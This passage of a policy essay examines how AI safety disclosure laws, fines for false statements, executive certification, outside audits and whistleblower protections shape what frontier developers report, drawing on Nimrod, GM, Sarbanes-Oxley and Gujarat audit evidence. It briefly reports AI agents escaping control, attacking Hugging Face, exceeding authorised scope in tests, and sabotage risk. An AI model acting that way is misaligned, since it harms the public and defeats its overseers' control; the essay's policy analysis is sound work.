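Yet Haddon-Cave wrote that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that writers would start by looking for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

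In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed problems with military safety cases more generally, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, audits that checked only the process, and documents that sat on a shelf. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend most of their time arguing that a system is safe rather than making it safe. Crash inquiries can't show how often safety cases prevent crashes, because they don't examine flights that land safely.

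### Documentation inside AI teams

The studies of AI developers are small, and most concern fairness or data quality rather than catastrophic risk. In the most encouraging one, published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven also received a datasheet, which describes where the data came from and what it contains. These 11 mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the other 12.

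Disclosure laws mainly affect the people who have to write datasheets, rather than readers like those Boyd tested. In 2022 Amy Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer a datasheet template's questions about their own data. They generally didn't see what the questions had to do with responsible AI. They also wanted to automate as much of the work as possible, which would save time but mean that filling in the datasheet no longer prompted them to think.

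Avinash Bhat and colleagues built a tool that prompted data scientists to complete a model card while they were developing a model. They reported in 2023 that it improved the documentation in a laboratory study. Development is a better time to ask for this information than the day before release, but the study measured the quality of the cards rather than of the models.

For a 2020 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Many of them said fairness work depended on individuals who chose to raise problems. A checklist could help those people, because an engineer's request for a week to test a model on different accents is harder to refuse when the engineer can point to a blank line on a required form. The participants also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. The researchers didn't study how product teams used the finished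 checklist, so they couldn't say whether it more often helped people raise problems or was filled in without thought.

Sanna Ali and colleagues found in 2023 that raising ethical problems can be risky for technology workers. The workers they interviewed struggled to get attention for ethics when companies rewarded product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. A written duty to raise problems might protect them, but only if managers can't reassign that duty when they reorganise the team.

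In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst considers what would happen if the law required companies to write these assessments. He distinguishes two aims: making developers think about harm early enough to change the design, and producing records from which regulators can learn. He expects the desire for profit and the fear of lawsuits to weaken the first aim, because only the company knows enough to do the assessment and it keeps a lot of discretion. He still favours assessments, since even imperfect records would show policymakers how companies test their systems and what they find difficult. That argument assumes that someone outside the company reads the records, and it is much weaker if the company's lawyers have removed any mention of the difficulties.

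### Outside reviewers and a shelved model

Developers have begun to let outsiders criticise their risk reports. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked external experts to review how it had tested the risk that someone could retrain them to cause harm. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11. The review improved the tests, but there is no public evidence that it affected the decision to release the models.

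In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the people using it, along with a review by METR. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR accepted that conclusion but publicly disputed parts of the argument for it. Anthropic had already released the model in May, so the review could improve only later reports and decisions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach in 2026, OpenAI excluded its own management failures from their remit. So far, outside reviewers have influenced the quality of the analysis more than what companies release.

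Internal tests at OpenAI seem to have changed a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. This counts against the view that safety testing at AI companies is purely ceremonial.

The public evidence doesn't show that a disclosure law led to the decision. SB 53 doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that fails such a test. OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous behaviour long before the law took effect, and it had strong reasons for caution after the Hugging Face breach in July and another escape in September. The public also learned of the decision from a newspaper. A shelved model may never need a transparency report, so the public record under SB 53 will tend to omit the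 cases where testing worked best.

The law may still have contributed in ways outsiders can't see. OpenAI's internal records could show whether staff had written down a limit before running the test, and whether anyone cited the company's legally binding framework when arguing for delay. If managers instead decided after seeing the results and the headlines, the framework probably mattered little.

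### Whether publication harms candour

Staff may write less in a document if they expect the public to read it. The clearest examples of people avoiding written records come from companies that feared lawsuits. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. He found no formal instruction against taking notes, but a 2008 training presentation, which regulators later made public, had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports.

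Some technology companies also avoid leaving a paper trail. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google had gone to do so. Staff chats disappeared after a day unless someone chose to keep them, and employees had learned to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that the company could claim legal privilege.

Employees at both companies feared that a court or regulator would obtain the documents, which can happen whether or not a company publishes anything. Neither company was responding to a duty to publish its safety deliberations. Confidential filing would therefore remove only part of the pressure, because a lawyer who worries about the attorney general will edit a confidential report to the state as carefully as a public one.

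The US Federal Reserve provides a rare measurement of how publication affects discussion. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared, with more figures and a wider range of topics, but they also took part in less back-and-forth and kept closer to the chairman's subjects. The three economists judged that the benefit outweighed the harm. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, however, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement.

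An engineer at an AI company has more to lose than a central banker with a secure term. She could lose her job, and the company could lose a lawsuit because of what she said. Publishing the minutes of a safety meeting would therefore probably do more harm than the Fed's experience suggests. That experience is little evidence about the effects of publishing a test result.

### Confidential and public filing

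US law already protects some internal deliberation. When a privacy group asked for draft privacy assessments of an airline-passenger screening system, a federal court refused to order their release because officials had written them before reaching a decision. This protection lets staff raise tentative concerns without having them reported in the press. Bamberger and Mulligan object that it also keeps outside experts away until the design is nearly final, when they can usually change only details.

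Neither confidentiality nor publication guarantees that a safety document will be candid. The Nimrod safety case wasn't public, and the small group who read it shared the assumption that made it worthless. The State Department published a passport assessment that left out a danger its own staff were discussing. Publishing the proposed rule still helped, because people outside the project could ask about skimming.

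For frontier AI, a confidential filing can contain details that would be dangerous to publish, such as which safeguards failed against which attacks. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk could include such details. They would be most useful if the officials who read them had the skill and time to ask hard questions before a model went into use. Otherwise the state would be reassured by a document only because nobody had challenged it, as the UK Ministry of Defence was by the Nimrod safety case.

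A regulator could also split an assessment into a public part and a part for inspectors. In the passport case, the State Department could have published the chip's reading range, the planned safeguards and the date of the skimming tests, and shown the emails in which its staff argued about them only to an inspector. Outside experts would then have known enough to object in 2003 or 2004, while the department could still change the design cheaply.

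## Evidence on liability, executive certification and outside audit

An inspector with access to a company's private records may be able to show that one of its public statements is false, and the state can then fine the company. If the state punishes only false statements, companies have a reason to keep their statements too vague to be false.

### Why fines for false statements can reward vagueness

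Suppose a developer is considering the sentence "Our filters block 99% of requests for help with dangerous viruses." It thinks the claim has a 5% chance of being false and that the state would detect a false claim 40% of the time. The chance of a fine is 5% of 40%, or 2%. A $1 million fine would cost the developer $20,000 on average, and a $100 million fine would cost $2 million. "We apply appropriate safeguards" would cost nothing in either case, so raising the fine makes the vague sentence more attractive.

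Now suppose the state also fines the developer $1 million for omitting the figure. Omissions are easy to see, so the state catches 80% of them. The developer can also spend $300,000 on better tests before publishing, which cuts the chance that its claim is false from 5% to 1%.

| Average cost to the developer | $1 million fine for a false claim | $100 million fine for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
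| Vague text, no fine for omission | $0 | $0 |
| Vague text, with the fine for omission | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Specific claim, no extra tests | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Specific claim after extra tests | $304,000 | $700,000 |

If there is no fine for omission, the developer writes vague text however large the fine for falsehood is. If there is one, a developer facing the smaller fine for falsehood publishes the figure without further checks, while one facing the larger fine pays for the tests first. A large fine for falsehood can therefore make claims more accurate, but only if vague text is expensive too.

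Better detection can backfire in the same way. If an auditor raised the chance of catching a false claim to 80%, the tested claim would cost the developer $1.1 million under the larger fine, and the developer would go back to vague text. To prevent this, the state would have to raise the omission fine as well.

The example leaves out any sales or goodwill that a specific claim brings. It also assumes the state can define an omission, which legislatures often fail to do. California's law on training data requires developers to provide a "high-level summary", but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement clause of its own. xAI has challenged even this requirement in court, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

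Under US securities law, a company that mentions a subject also takes on a legal risk that a silent one avoids. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for pure silence, even about a fact the SEC required it to disclose. They can still sue over a half-truth, and the SEC can still act against a silent company.

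### How lawsuits shape wording

The 1995 safe harbour for forecasts was meant to reward specific warnings by protecting companies whose cautions are "meaningful". But it also protects a company if investors fail to show that it knew the forecast was false, so a company can win even if its warning was vague. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court found the company's warning too vague to qualify as meaningful, partly because the company had repeated it after learning more about the risk. American Express still won because the investors hadn't shown that it knew its forecast was wrong.

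Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied companies' risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the text more and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the rule because companies less likely to be sued improved theirs. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can improve warnings if good ones offer some protection, and that a mandate can extend the improvement to companies at lower risk.

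However, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure from 1996 to 2005 and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. The lawsuits may not be the cause, because companies that are sued are often in other trouble that could also make them disclose less, although the study tried to account for this. Changes in the law allow a cleaner comparison, and they suggest the opposite effect. Joel Houston and colleagues found in 2019 that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when court rulings made lawsuits less likely, and more when lawsuits became more likely. The change was mainly in forecasts of bad news.

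These results may be compatible. Shareholders often sue because a company hid bad news, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to disclose bad news early. But a company whose own statements have just been quoted in a complaint may conclude that it should have said less. If a law punished false claims about safety but not silence, an AI developer would mostly feel pressure to say less.

Courts also dismiss some claims because the statements were too general for investors to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to following regulations shortly before a regulator sanctioned it for serious violations. The appeals court ruled that such generic statements couldn't have misled the shareholders. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that saying "We take compliance seriously" is safer than describing what the company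 does to comply.

### Making executives sign

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make individuals answer for company reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify every annual and quarterly report. The Act has two separate certification rules:

- Section 302: the officers have read the report and know of nothing materially false or misleading in it. They are responsible for the controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated those controls.
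- Section 906: the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies this knowing it to be untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was wilful.

Section 302 covers internal controls because an officer could otherwise stay safe by staying ignorant.

Evidence is mixed on whether investors trust certified reports more. In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent reports. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found no significant reaction in share prices, trading volume or volatility, either for companies whose officers certified on time or for those whose officers didn't. Investors may already have known whose accounts to doubt. But Beverly Hirtle (2006) found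 that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. Her sample was small, but the result may be relevant to AI developers, which are also hard to judge from outside.

Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou found that companies reported more cautiously after certification began. Companies made less use of accounting discretion to raise their profits and were quicker to recognise losses than gains. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their accounts less after 2002, but did more to change the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or advertising.

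John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that research attributing the improvement to the Act was weak. It is hard to credit executive certification in particular, because Congress also created a new audit regulator and restricted auditors' consulting work, and the preceding accounting scandals had caused widespread alarm.

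Officers have rarely faced criminal punishment for false certification under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The first case came in 2003, when Weston Smith, a former finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, but a jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since, perhaps because they can usually charge the same people with ordinary fraud. The SEC brings civil claims over false certifications more often, usually alongside other accounting charges. There seems to be no complete count of the criminal or civil cases.

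People whom regulators catch misreporting finances usually face serious consequences. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues traced 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2006, and found that about 93% lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges. But Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, slightly below the 40% detection rate in the virus-filter example.

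SB 53 doesn't require an executive to certify a framework or a transparency report, but California has begun to require something similar in privacy law. National Law Review (2026) reports that companies must submit a senior executive's attestation with a summary of their privacy risk assessments by April 2028.

Certification would be harder to use for frontier AI than for financial accounts, because accounting standards define what a fair report contains. An executive who certified that "our safeguards are appropriate" would promise almost nothing. A more useful certificate would read, "I have read the results of every dangerous-capability test we ran on this model, and this report mentions each one that crossed a threshold in our framework." An investigator could check that against the test logs. Every developer could use the same wording, as companies do under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the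 certificate's purpose is to make a named person liable.

### False statements under the AI laws

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes the New York and Illinois bans as similar. The European rule instead covers what a company tells the regulator.

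| Law | What is banned | Defence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | The statement was made in good faith and was reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Good faith | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027; framework duties from 2028 | Much the same | Good faith and reasonableness | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
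| EU AI Act | Giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | The company was neither negligent nor acting on purpose | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A large developer under SB 53 has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, or 3%. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, though it doesn't seem to have announced one. The European rule also covers incomplete answers, so a vague reply is riskier there than in the American states.

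California's law does penalise some omissions. It sets the same maximum fine, $1 million, for failing to publish "a compliant document" as for making a false statement. A framework that skipped one of the ten required topics would probably not be compliant. But the law only requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, and a paragraph of stock phrases might satisfy that. If a court or regulator decided that such a paragraph wasn't enough, developers would face both of the fines in the virus-filter example. Even then, a $1 million fine for false statements would give them little reason to check their figures.

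SB 53's ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but its fine applies only to large ones. A small developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without owing a fine under it. The attorney general might still be able to use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

The good-faith exception partly corrects the incentive to be vague. A developer that tests its filters properly, publishes the result and later turns out to be wrong should owe nothing, which makes a specific claim safer. The claim must be reasonable as well as made in good faith, so a sincere but careless one isn't protected. The exception could also protect a developer that interprets an ambiguous framework in its own favor, the problem raised in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

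### Cases so far

US authorities have punished several companies for false claims about AI, which the press calls AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had falsely claimed to use its clients' data to improve its AI's predictions. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

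The cases were possible partly because investigators could check these claims against records. The claims also concerned what a product could do, and the victims were clients or investors. The SEC doesn't appear to have brought a case against a frontier developer over a statement about catastrophic risk.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). "Constant oversight" is specific enough for monitoring logs to disprove. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office also argues the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". If it was,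 OpenAI would find it harder to claim that its assurances were reasonable.

IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair-competition law. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. But it has also asked the court to order changes at OpenAI and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. These other remedies may matter more than the penalties, just as losing its permits hurt Cruise more than its fines did.

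The case could also produce better disclosure than the filings have. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that the exchange of evidence before trial might give a fuller account of what happened. That depends on the case not settling first. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

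Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, without relying on a certification law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. If he had signed a certificate about specific tests, the state might find it easier to show what he knew.

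No penalty under SB 53 had become public by late November 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The low chance of detection may partly explain the lack of SB 53 penalties. In late 2025 California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). However, an investigator still needs a reason to open an investigation.

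### Illinois's audits

Outside auditors could supply that reason. Large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe the reasons for each deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can be fined for skipping the audit, just as it can for failing to publish its framework.

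The law may have effects outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three similar state laws to act as a national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If a developer uses one framework for all of them, an Illinois auditor will also check the promises it made in California.

An audit of this kind tests compliance, so if a developer promised only "robust evaluations", an auditor who finds any serious evaluation can report that the developer complied. Illinois could make its audits more useful by telling auditors to list the commitments that were too vague to check. The developer would have to publish the list, which would also mildly penalize vagueness.

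Auditors will probably see much more than the public. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, gives them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. For the first time, someone outside the company would routinely see what it redacts. But the state gets the redacted audit report, so officials may have to rely on the auditor's judgment of the material they can't see.

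### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. The hiring audits in New York City also came from supposedly independent auditors, but one based its results on random numbers.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where many polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported what happened at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

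- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors measured some of the same chimneys again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Many of the same firms worked under both systems, which shows that the problem was the auditors' incentives rather than their skill. The experiment can't show which change mattered most.

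Checking the auditors also seems to help in finance. Some countries have refused to let the American audit regulator inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

The engrossed Illinois bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. In Gujarat, factories under similar conditions got the readings they wanted. The bill also lets the developer stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, which protects secrets but would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

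Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system fairly cheaply, because only a few developers are large enough to need an audit. Levi and colleagues note that the state may already charge these developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running the law. A similar fee could pay auditors assigned by the state. A shortage of experts would be a harder problem, because most people who can judge a frontier model's safety have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on developers for access to models.

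California's 2026 laws might provide a list of auditors to choose from. National Law Review reports that AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a register of AI auditors, and that SB 813 directs the agency to oversee "independent verification organizations". Neither law seems to require frontier developers to get an annual audit, as Illinois does. A register that only listed names would do little good, but the agency could require auditors to disclose their clients and could remove auditors whose work failed a recheck.

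The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker still. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles promising "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. A company can leave a voluntary accord, and "robust" is as hard to check as "appropriate". Still, regulators could probably treat it as deceptive if a company announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no such audit existed.

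### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about misconduct before auditors do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, while auditors revealed 10% and the SEC revealed 7%.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or managers who can act on the report, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates and share the reports with senior management every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

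The main gap in California's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualified. Contractors and outside testers don't count as employees, and many engineers who work on a model have no formal responsibility for its safety. Illinois's engrossed bill uses the same definition.

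"Illusion" may be too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team sees that managers have switched off a model's monitoring. If the company's framework promised monitoring, she can report a violation and the general law should protect her. If the framework promised only "appropriate oversight", it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law, and she may not be protected. A vague framework therefore gives employees less to report and auditors less to check.

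SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and by late 2024 had awarded more than $2.2 billion. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that this programme reduced accounting fraud by 12–22% at the companies most exposed to it. Copying the programme would do little under SB 53 unless California also raised its fines. Thirty percent of the $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, which is probably less than many AI researchers would lose by giving up their jobs and shares.
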